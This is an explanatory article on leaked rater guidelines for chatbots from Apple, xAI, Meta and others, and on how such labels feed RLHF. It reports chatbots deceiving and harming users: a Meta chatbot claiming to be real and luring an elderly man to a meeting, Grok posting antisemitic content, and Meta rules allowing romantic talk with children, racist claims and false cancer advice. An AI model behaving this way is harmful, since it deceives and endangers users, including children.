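# Leaked instructions to AI trainers on political and sensitive content, 2024–2025

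## What are AI trainers told to do, and where do their instructions fit in?

Companies that build chatbots pay many people to write, compare and grade answers. These workers are called AI trainers, data annotators or raters, among other names. They follow rater guidelines, which are written rules and examples that show which answers to prefer, reject or rewrite. Developers keep these guidelines confidential, but in 2024 and 2025 reporters obtained several of them, covering work on chatbots from Apple, Google, Meta, xAI and others. Some of the rules dealt with race, sex, elections, vaccines and what xAI called "woke ideology".

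Apple's version of the job is among the best documented, because Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarizes in detail a 170-page manual dated 27 January 2025. Suppose a user in Britain asks for a 200-word explanation of income tax, and the rater sees two answers. The first is accurate and 205 words long. The second reads well, but it is 500 words long and refers the user to the IRS, the American tax authority.

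The rater first decides whether the request itself is clear and harmless, then grades each answer separately on six scales: following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Apple tolerated a deviation of about 5 per cent from a requested word count, so the first answer passes on length. The second does not. It also fails on language, because Apple told raters to mark down information that does not fit the user's country. The rating tool enforces some of these rules by blocking the top satisfaction grade for any answer that is wordy, not fully truthful or even slightly harmful. After grading both answers, the rater compares them, choosing between "much better", "better", "slightly better" and "same". Here the rater records the first answer as much better, and this recorded judgment is called a label.

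Raters can settle that case by counting words, but for a question about immigration or a contested election, they depend on what the manual counts as harm. Apple decided that a harmful answer loses however helpful it is, and it listed "intolerant" answers as harmful. Whoever defines intolerance therefore decides some of the comparisons in advance.

Other developers arrange the work differently. According to Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, OpenAI's raters read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated answers. Elsewhere, raters may give only a yes or no, or explain in free text how the model could improve, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The paper warns that unclear instructions can systematically bias the feedback as well as lower its quality.

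### What the labels are for

Some of the raters' work goes into fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on chosen examples or ratings. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, answered in two sentences and stopped. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, developers collect good example answers, which raters can write or rewrite, and train the model to produce similar text, one small piece at a time.

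Developers also use comparisons like the one about income tax to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the reward model gives each answer a single number. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards the answers that score well. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters only have to pick the better answer, not write one themselves. Lambert reports that what a model learns this way carries over to new subjects far better than what it learns by copying examples.

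RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. Developers also train models on problems whose solutions a program can check. No program can check an answer about affirmative action in that way, so politically sensitive answers still depend on a grader's preferences. Snoswell points out in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that either human reviewers or AI systems grade the chatbot's answers, using manuals from the developers.

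Raters also test models. Asked about its raters, Google told the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", in a statement quoted by Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Apple likewise says it hires vendors to evaluate its models. A rule used only in testing does not by itself change what a chatbot writes, but it can still affect the chatbot indirectly. A company that grades each new version by its raters' standards has a reason to release the one that scores best. Researchers can also use the same feedback to retrain a model, as 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* explains. A leaked manual seldom shows whether the developer used the labels for testing or training.

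### From developer to vendor to rater

Most raters do not work for the company whose chatbot they grade. The developer hires a data vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters, and the vendor passes on the rules. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 such vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. Some vendors are outsourcing firms that employ or contract workers, and others are online platforms that pay by the task or project.

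Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025) from a person who works with raters at one vendor, GlobalLogic. About 200 people at the Barcelona office of TransPerfect, a translation company, rate answers for Apple. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others.

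Each link can add its own rules. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that told raters at the vendor Surge AI which websites to use and which to avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it (Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*). If so, raters were fine-tuning Anthropic's models with a list that Anthropic had never approved. A vendor's document is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer wants than a document issued under the developer's name.

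Trainers may also fail to follow the rules. Cox found that vendors had dismissed several contractors for letting AI do their rating. Another person, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Guidelines therefore show what a company asked for, but not whether trainers did it.

Tech companies, their data vendors and the contractors who train the models are all subject to confidentiality. Apple marked its manual for internal use only. The contractors who talked to Cox spoke anonymously because their terms forbade them to talk to the press. Amazon recommends data vendors to its cloud customers and checks whether a vendor's employees sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to disclose which annotation firms they used, according to Silva.

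Part of the motive is commercial, because a manual listing what raters should fix also reveals a product's weaknesses. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the files the vendor Scale AI left open to the public included at least seven confidential Google manuals, which described the trouble Google's chatbot Bard had with complex questions. When Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google moved to cut its ties with the firm, reportedly to keep its plans and data from a competitor.

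### Policies, prompts and filters

Public argument about chatbots often runs rater guidelines together with other instruments that developers use to steer a model.

A published behaviour policy is a developer's public statement of how its models should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers write these policies for outsiders as well as for their own staff. Rater guidelines are far more detailed, because thousands of people must use them to judge individual cases quickly and consistently. When Politico asked Apple about its rater guidelines in 2025, the company pointed to its four Responsible AI Principles, which are too general to use for grading an answer about vaccines, for example.

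A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives to the finished chatbot at the start of each conversation. It changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately, without retraining, and the developer can remove it just as quickly. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that in July 2025 xAI added a line to the public system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. That line was not in the confidential documents that xAI gave its raters, whom it calls tutors. The tutors' rules could affect Grok only through training or testing, and changing the system prompt would not undo what Grok had already learned in training.

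Filters block certain requests before the model answers, or certain answers before the user sees them, without changing the model itself. Snoswell classes the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's censorship of discussion of Tiananmen Square as filtering. To a user, a filtered answer can look the same as a refusal that the model learned from raters.

Meta's leaked document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It governed raters' work along with much else, so it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Apple's manual was for judging which of two answers was better. Meta's document instead separated permitted answers from forbidden ones, and cautioned that permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots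 hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

### The leaks and how they happened

Leaks of this kind predate 2024. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results kept leaking until the company began to publish them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) recalls, and Bloomberg had reported on internal instructions for Bard's raters while the chatbot still had that name. The main cases since then are these:

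- December 2024: TechCrunch reported Google's instructions to GlobalLogic's raters on Gemini, the successor to Bard, as Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* relates. Google's answer to later reporting on its raters was that ratings do not directly affect its models.
- February 2025: Business Insider described xAI's onboarding documents for Grok's tutors. Snoswell, summarising the story, mentions no reply from xAI.
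- April 2025: Search Engine Land summarised Apple's manual. Apple had not answered by the time of publication.
- June 2025: Business Insider found Scale AI's files on projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.
- July 2025: Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI. Surge accepted that the document was its own but called it old and purely for internal research.
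- July 2025: Business Insider obtained Surge's list of websites for work on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had been unaware of it.
- August 2025: Reuters reported on Meta's standards. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and called some of its examples erroneous.
- September 2025: Politico compared two versions of Apple's guidelines, as MobileSyrup (2025) noted at the time. Apple denied any change of policy but did not deny the specific edits.
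- September 2026: 404 Media described OpenAI's guides for Project Lily. OpenAI explained how it tries to strip personal data from chats before raters read them, which amounts to confirming that they do.

The disputes in these reports are over what a document meant, how old it was or whose it was, and no company calls its document a forgery. The companies' answers are also worth checking. Surge told Inc. that its guidelines were "several years old", but Futurism noted that they were last updated in July 2024, a year before the story.

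Anonymous workers supplied some of the material. Search Engine Land received Apple's manual from a source it had vetted, and 404 Media asks people who review prompts for AI companies to get in touch from a non-work device. Much of the rest was exposed through carelessness. Scale AI ran client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit; Business Insider read thousands of pages across 85 of them. Surge's guidelines and its list of websites had also been left open. An earlier version of Apple's manual had been on the web for some time before the newer one leaked.

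Documents can also become public through court discovery, which requires the parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents that may then appear in public filings. None of the reports listed here cites a court case as the source of its documents. Legislators can also demand documents. After the Reuters story, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, opened an investigation and demanded every version of Meta's standards by 19 September 2025.

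However these instructions become public, readers mostly see the parts that a reporter chose. Search Engine Land published a summary and a few screenshots of Apple's 170 pages. Reuters quoted a small share of more than 200 pages from Meta, and Meta declined to provide the revised text. Reporters have good reasons to publish only parts, such as protecting sources, but they also have a reason to pick the most startling lines, and readers cannot check the surrounding text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, found the secrecy understandable but regretted it, because such rulebooks are "some of the best documentation out there" on how chatbots can be expected to behave.

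Politico reported that Apple's newer guidelines gave raters more detail on how to handle questions about Donald Trump. According to 9to5Mac's summary, Politico also found that Apple had not changed how the model should ultimately behave towards him. Without that second finding, the added detail would suggest that Apple wanted its model to treat Trump differently.

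## What did xAI tell the people who trained Grok?

xAI, the company Elon Musk launched in 2023, told the tutors who trained its chatbot, Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". This was more direct than Apple's manual, where Politico had to compare two versions to find the political edits. Business Insider reported xAI's instructions in February 2025, in *Inside Grok's war on "woke"*, after seeing internal documents and interviewing seven current and former workers. xAI did not comment.

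The instruction matched what Musk was already saying in public. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, he had repeatedly accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt their work, and he promised that xAI would focus on truth "whether politically correct or not". After the first Grok launched to paying subscribers in December 2023, it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender identity, and the researcher David Rozado placed it slightly further left than ChatGPT on a political questionnaire. Musk promised to act immediately to bring it closer to neutral.

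xAI also recruits tutors itself, whereas its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) notes. The onboarding document for Grok's tutors was therefore xAI's own and not a vendor's, although no named person has taken responsibility for approving it.

### Spotting "woke" answers

In that document, xAI called wokeness "a breeding ground for bias". It also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including political or climate activism and what xAI called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism.

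A rule against raising a subject unprompted is milder than a ban on discussing it, but it can still change an answer a good deal. If a user asks why house prices differ so much between two neighbourhoods of an American city, a tutor applying the rule strictly could mark Grok down for mentioning racial discrimination in mortgage lending, because the user never mentioned race. Such discrimination is part of the history of many American cities, so an answer that omits it may be incomplete. The rule no longer applies if the user asks whether discrimination played a part, so it mainly affects the explanations Grok gives to people who don't already have one in mind.

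Snoswell reports two more instructions from the onboarding documents. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Each instruction is reasonable alone, but the two can conflict. If a user is convinced that vaccines cause autism, stating the evidence plainly denies the user's bias, while presenting both sides as credible gives merit to a side that has none.

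Grok could correct facts without taking sides on values, but its answers would then depend heavily on which questions tutors treat as factual. For example, tutors would have to decide whether it is a fact or an opinion that a diversity programme discriminates against white applicants. xAI warned tutors about "woke ideology" but not about any ideology on the right, which hints that they should doubt the left.

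### The marked examples

xAI gave tutors examples of Grok's answers along with its verdicts on them, and these show more than the general rules do. It marked an answer about the border as a violation, and did the same with one about a diversity quota at Disney. For the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people, xAI wanted "a hard yes" and marked Grok's answer as a violation. It praised an answer about the one-drop rule, the old American principle that a single Black ancestor made a person Black.

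Another example weighed misgendering someone against a nuclear war. The dilemma was already notorious from February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini said no. Few people of any political persuasion would defend that answer. The example teaches tutors to catch a fault that a rival's chatbot really had, so it is weak evidence of a political slant in xAI's rules.

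The other entries are harder to reconcile. In one, xAI asked for equal weight for differing views. In another, it asked for "a hard yes", which left no room for a qualification or a second view.

xAI could defend both verdicts by saying that the right border policy is a matter of values, on which Grok should be balanced, while racism against white people is a matter of fact. In everyday English, racism means prejudice or hostility because of race, and anyone can be its target. On that meaning the answer is simply yes, and a chatbot that hedges is being evasive. But some sociologists and activists define racism as prejudice backed by social power, and on that definition the answer is disputed. By insisting on a flat yes, xAI chose the everyday definition and told tutors to penalise an answer that explained the other. That is a defensible choice, since most users probably have the everyday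 meaning in mind. It is still a choice between two sides of a political argument.

A fairer test would apply the rules to a question that troubles the other side, such as "Can a law be racist if nobody intended it to be?" The answer again depends on the definition, but everyday usage favours the conservative answer less clearly here, because many people call a law racist for its effects. A neutral manual would let Grok explain the competing definitions in both cases or in neither. The reported examples include no such pair, so they don't show whether xAI applied one standard. The violations concern immigration, racism against white people and corporate diversity, all subjects on which American conservatives complain of liberal bias in chatbots. However, a reporter writing about a "war on woke" would have had little reason to include an answer that xAI marked down for leaning right.

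### "Political neutrality" and Project Aurora

xAI also had a project on "political neutrality". Business Insider found that the company told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, as Built In relates.

The project's name may have been honest even though the list was one-sided. If Grok started out left of centre, as Rozado's questionnaire suggested, every correction towards the centre would move it to the right. But reviewers who challenge only progressive ideas cannot tell when Grok has passed the centre. To do so, they would also have to challenge it on topics such as nationalism or the case for lower taxes, and mark down answers that were too sympathetic.

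Tutors also worked with political images, which Business Insider described in Project Aurora. The project shares its name with the image generator that xAI released in December 2024. Rules about balance help little here, because a single picture of a politician as a hero or a fool can't set out two views the way a written answer can. A tutor comparing two such pictures has to rely on other standards, such as how closely each one follows the request, or on personal taste.

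### What the workers made of it

Four of the workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to prioritize right-wing beliefs. One said they appeared to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Dave Lee, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, used that remark in his criticism of Grok. Another worker, who had experience in the job, considered the work normal. A researcher outside the company saw the rules as a reaction to the slant of other chatbots.

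These readings are more compatible than they look. The experienced worker is right that it is normal for a developer to tell raters which answers to mark down, as Apple did with its rule on "intolerant" answers. The four who saw a right-wing priority were objecting to the choices xAI had made. The outside researcher suggested a motive for the company that could also have led to a neutral chatbot or one with the opposite slant.

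Business Insider also reported a claim that xAI's training of new tutors filtered out people with left-leaning views. This is the most serious allegation in the story and the hardest to check. If it is true, xAI lost the people most likely to object to a bad example. A company could filter this way without asking about politics, by having new tutors grade sample answers and keeping only those whose verdicts matched its own. A person who thought "a hard yes" was too simple would then do badly. But an honest company would use the same test to check that its tutors had understood the guidelines, so one worker's impression is not enough to show which purpose it served.

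Lee also objects to the whole project because he thinks a chatbot with deliberately selective knowledge has limited practical use. He notes that when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the month of the leak, users of X complained that its answers seemed to grow more "woke" as it became more sophisticated. He takes this as a sign that better models arrive at such answers because they are true. That conclusion goes too far, because a larger model trained on left-leaning text could also reproduce the lean more faithfully. The complaints do suggest that a year or so of effort had not produced the chatbot Musk's supporters wanted.

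Musk was also dissatisfied with Grok's answers. When Grok later drew on Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog he was suing, he told it on X, "Your sourcing is terrible", and announced an update that week, according to Musk Watch. xAI made some of the changes that followed, including the July 2025 line about politically incorrect claims, through the system prompt rather than the tutors. The New York Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025).

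### More tutors, then fewer

xAI kept hiring tutors after the leak. The team grew by about 700 people between February and September 2025, when it reached 1,500, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Tutors earned $35 to $65 an hour, according to Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*.

Shortly before Musk left the Trump administration, xAI asked members of the human data team, which includes the tutors, to sign a document accepting exposure to abusive, violent and sexual content. The document warned them of possible psychological stress. Former employees confirmed the document to the Washington Post, as reported in HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*. In the following months, the team handled large amounts of sexual material, which xAI used to train Grok to hold sexual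 conversations with users.

The former employees saw this as a shift from xAI's original goal of speeding up scientific discovery to keeping users on the product. Musk was promoting "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend talking to Grok, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Training Grok to increase that time would give xAI a reason to prefer answers that please users, but its tutors were supposed to keep Grok from simply confirming what users already believed.

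The cuts began over a weekend in early September 2025, when xAI deactivated the Slack accounts of at least nine senior employees who had overseen the tutors. Supervisors then called tutors in one at a time and asked what they were working on and what value they added. This caused what one tutor called a "sense of panic". Al-Sibai wondered whether xAI was punishing the managers for Grok's antisemitic posts in July, but offered no evidence.

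On Friday evening, 12 September, xAI emailed at least 500 people to say it was shrinking its team of generalist tutors. They lost access to the company's systems that day but would be paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post promising to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger.

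The switch to specialists probably mattered for the political rules, though xAI did not present it that way. A doctor hired to grade answers about drug doses will rarely have to grade answers about Disney's hiring. Questions about the border or racism don't belong to any technical speciality, so they would fall to generalists. With fewer generalists, xAI either had fewer people grading political answers or gave more of that grading to others, perhaps to AI systems.

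In early 2026 xAI was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians to train Grok. It laid off more staff in March and had paused this hiring by June, partly because its human resources department could not keep up, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. The training team had hundreds of members by then. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that an engineer from Starlink, the satellite-internet service of Musk's SpaceX, took charge of the team that month. SpaceX had merged with xAI about four months earlier.

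These reports concern who trains Grok and contain little about whether xAI has rewritten its political guidance, but the company's public statements suggest that its aim has not changed. When xAI released Grok 4.20 in early 2026, a spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Fox News, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk praised it as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered no, ChatGPT and Claude had ultimately answered yes, and Gemini had called the matter complex.

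When another user demanded a yes or no on whether Donald Trump was right to authorise strikes on Iran, Grok answered yes. This is as blunt as "a hard yes", but harder to defend because a definition can't settle the question. Under xAI's own rule against imposing opinions, a tutor should have marked the answer down. Musk and other enthusiasts picked these exchanges to show Grok at its most decisive, so the exchanges are not evidence of how it usually answers.

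A lawsuit may reveal more. Devin Kim, an engineer who led work on tools for xAI's post-training research, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. He says in his complaint, quoted in Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, that after the antisemitic posts of July 2025 he worked to re-evaluate Grok's "political bias and discriminatory tendencies". He had planned to present his findings in the week of 15 September, just after the tutor layoffs, but says xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him first.

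Kim blames Ba rather than Musk, who he says had told the company to set up proper safety testing. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when Financial Express published *Is Grok unsafe?*. The allegations come from one side and concern how xAI tested Grok more than what it told tutors. But if the case reaches discovery, Kim's lawyers could ask for the company's records on Grok's political bias, which may include the tutors' instructions.

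## What did Meta's rules allow its chatbots to say?

xAI's instructions dealt largely with political slant. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the 200-page rulebook that Reuters revealed in August 2025, covered much more, including racial insults, false medical claims, violent pictures and romantic talk with children. Staff and contractors applied it to Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, and to the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

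Meta explained the rules mainly through examples. Each entry has a sample prompt, acceptable and unacceptable answers, and the reasoning behind them, according to Bellan (2025) in *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. A contractor with an unfamiliar prompt could find the most similar example and apply the same reasoning. This helps thousands of people make consistent judgments, but it also means they will copy a bad example many times.

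### Insults and false claims

Meta banned hate speech, except for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race. In the entry that drew most attention, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The answer Meta accepted asserts this outright, cites the gap in average IQ scores and calls it a fact. Wilkins notes in *Mark Zuckerberg Has No Problem With People Using His AI* that the answer Meta rejected is nearly identical, except that it also compares Black people to monkeys, so Meta disallowed dehumanising language but allowed the claim about intelligence.

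Such a distinction has some merit, because people have good reasons to ask chatbots for one-sided arguments, such as preparing for a debate, and contractors can spot a dehumanising phrase more consistently than they can judge an idea. But the accepted answer is a poor example even of a one-sided argument. It moves from a gap in test scores to a claim about intelligence without mentioning schooling, poverty or the limits of the tests, and it includes no sign that someone requested the argument. If a user pasted it into a post, it would be racist propaganda with the crudest line removed.

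As worded, the exception would also cover demeaning statements about white people, men or Christians. The published examples include no such statements, so they don't show whether Meta applied the exception evenly. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) connects the rules to Meta's campaign against "woke AI", for which it had hired the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on political bias. The article gives no evidence that Starbuck had any part in the standards. Meta hired him after one of its chatbots falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of January 2021.

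Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to write a false story if it stated explicitly that the story was untrue. The example in the rules was an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia. Anyone who shared such an article could delete the disclaimer, so later readers might not know the story was false.

Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Meta considered the answer obviously wrong but accepted it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Users did see a general warning at the start of a chat that some messages might be inaccurate.

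Yet Meta also barred its chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend". Under the two rules, a chatbot could tell a cancer patient that crystals were the usual treatment, as long as it didn't recommend them. A frightened patient could take either statement as advice to use crystals. The ban may have reduced Meta's legal exposure, but it did little to stop patients from believing something dangerous.

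Meta may have dealt with accuracy elsewhere. Apple graded truthfulness on a separate scale, and if Meta had similar guidelines, the crystal answer could have complied with policy but still scored low for quality. Treating every mistake as a policy violation would also be impractical, because no developer can guarantee that a chatbot never errs. Even so, it is odd for a document about content risks not to count a false cancer treatment as one.

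Meta's general warning also failed in a case that Horwitz reported alongside the standards. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke, exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. It then told him repeatedly that it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. Wongbandue fell while hurrying to catch a train there in March 2025 and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

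Meta's standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford wrote that a one-line disclaimer is unlikely to be enough, partly because a chatbot may contradict it later. The chatbot in this case did contradict its disclaimer. In a rulebook that lists what is unacceptable, leaving a behaviour out has much the same effect as permitting it, because a contractor who dislikes an answer has no rule to cite against it.

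### Violent pictures and public figures

Meta's rules allowed violent images as long as they did not show death or gore. In response to the prompt "kids fighting", Meta AI was allowed to show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one girl impaling another. It could show adults, including the elderly, being punched or kicked. If a user asked for a man disembowelling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it.

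In the chainsaw example, the chatbot makes a milder picture than the user wanted instead of refusing. Meta also used this technique for celebrities. It told contractors to reject outright two requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. For a third, which asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it suggested a picture of her holding "an enormous fish". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Bellan that the guidelines did not permit nude images.

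Substitution works well for Swift, because the user gets a joke instead of a sexual image of a real woman who never agreed to it. It works less well for the chainsaw request, because the milder picture still shows a man terrorising a woman, which is much of what the user asked for. Both substitutions pass a standard that prohibits only blood and death.

### Romantic talk with minors

Meta's most notorious rule allowed its chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes the next sentence, which barred them from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. A separate rule barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

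Even with these limits, the permission could harm children. Because the rule depended on how explicit the chatbot's words were, a chatbot could act as a child's romantic partner as long as it did not describe sex. A child can become attached to such a partner, or learn to see this kind of attention from an apparent adult as normal, even if the chatbot never says anything explicit.

The permission also covered young children. Meta offers its chatbots to users aged 13 and over, but in one entry the user says they are eight, and Meta accepted an answer that dwelt admiringly on the child's body. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025), Senator Edward Markey objected that Meta had written examples about children it says it does not allow on the service. That part of his complaint is weak, because children lie about their age and a careful company would plan for an eight-year-old using the chatbot.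 But the obvious plan is to end the conversation or change the subject.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. Meta has to decide whether to leave up a racist paragraph that someone posts on Facebook, but if Meta AI writes the paragraph, the words come from Meta's own product. Douek said the law had no answers yet but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

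The legal uncertainty matters because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, another of the experts Hendrix consulted, wants lawmakers to make clear that this protection does not cover chatbots. Some civil society groups counter that a chatbot's output is partly the expression of the user who asked for it. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the race paragraph, since the user supplied the thesis, but much less so for Wongbandue's chat, in which the chatbot proposed the meeting and he had never asked for romance.

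In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz pointed out that Meta's rules were inconsistent about whether they held chatbots or users to a higher standard. He thought a user could probably post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI would refuse to make. But he was confident that a person who talked to a child on Facebook the way the standards let a chatbot talk would be breaking Meta's rules.

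One possible explanation is that Meta's staff carried over habits from moderating social media. A moderator leaves a post up unless it breaks a rule, and so asks how bad it is. That makes sense for other people's speech, but a company deciding what its own product should write can ask for more, such as whether the answer is true or helps the user.

### What "acceptable" means in training

Meta said that acceptable answers need not be ideal, so its standards set a minimum. Meta was telling contractors which answers not to penalise, whereas xAI told its tutors what to reward when it demanded "a hard yes".

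Suppose a user asks for the paragraph on race and intelligence, and the model produces two answers. One is the paragraph in its accepted form, and the other declines to write it and explains what can and can't be concluded from the gap in test scores. A contractor who checks only for violations gives both the same passing mark, so training on those marks leaves the model with whatever tendency it already had. Horwitz described the effect to Hendrix in similar terms, saying that when an answer was acceptable, Meta would not "mess with the model" to change it.

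If contractors must also choose the better answer, they need other criteria, and those criteria determine what the model learns. Contractors would favour the racist paragraph if told to reward following the user's instructions, or the explanation if told to reward accuracy. The standards allow either choice, so a permission alone doesn't show whether Meta's training made a behaviour more common, less common or neither.

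A minimum standard can still have a large effect. A model that often writes nasty but permitted answers can pass a test that counts only violations. Contractors who write training examples may also use a sample answer as a template, which would teach the model to imitate an answer the standards merely tolerated. Horwitz called the standards "an operational document" that Meta was using to train the model, but his reporting does not show whether Meta used it in either of these ways. Markey asked the company to explain.

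The caveat is a reasonable defence of some entries, because a model trained on the internet will sometimes produce nonsense about crystals, and a company may prefer that its contractors work on worse faults. But it is a poor defence of the rule on children. Contractors can easily recognise a chatbot flirting with a user who has given their age as eight, and Meta could have forbidden it in one line. Instead, someone considered the case, wrote out an answer and labelled it acceptable.

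### What Meta changed first

Reuters sent Meta questions in early August 2025. Before Reuters published its story, Meta removed the passages that allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone called the passages erroneous and said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but he acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

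He also said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about. Horwitz wrote that chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults. Meta would not comment on the race entry. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child safety group Heat Initiative, told Bellan she would not take the company's word for the removal and called on it to publish the updated guidelines so that parents could read them.

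On 29 August Meta announced further restrictions for teenagers. It said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them, or to hold potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. The chatbots would direct them to professional help instead. Meta also blocked teenagers from some user-made chatbots, including "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", and left them with characters for education and creativity. Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called the changes interim.

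Otway also acknowledged that the chatbots had been able to discuss all these subjects with teenagers in ways that Meta had considered appropriate, according to Zeff (2025) in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. This seems to conflict with Stone's account of a mistake. Both could be true if Meta had meant to allow some innocent talk about romance and only the worst examples were errors, but neither spokesperson said so.

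### The contractor guidelines of autumn 2025

In late September, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were then using. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, the guidelines still divided content into acceptable and unacceptable, but they changed what belonged in each category. Meta now barred romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. It also barred anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse.

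The new rule is stricter than the old one, and it is better because contractors no longer have to judge how explicit a romantic conversation with a child has become. They only have to decide whether the chatbot is taking part in one. They still need to know that the user is a minor, which is difficult when users lie about their age or never mention it.

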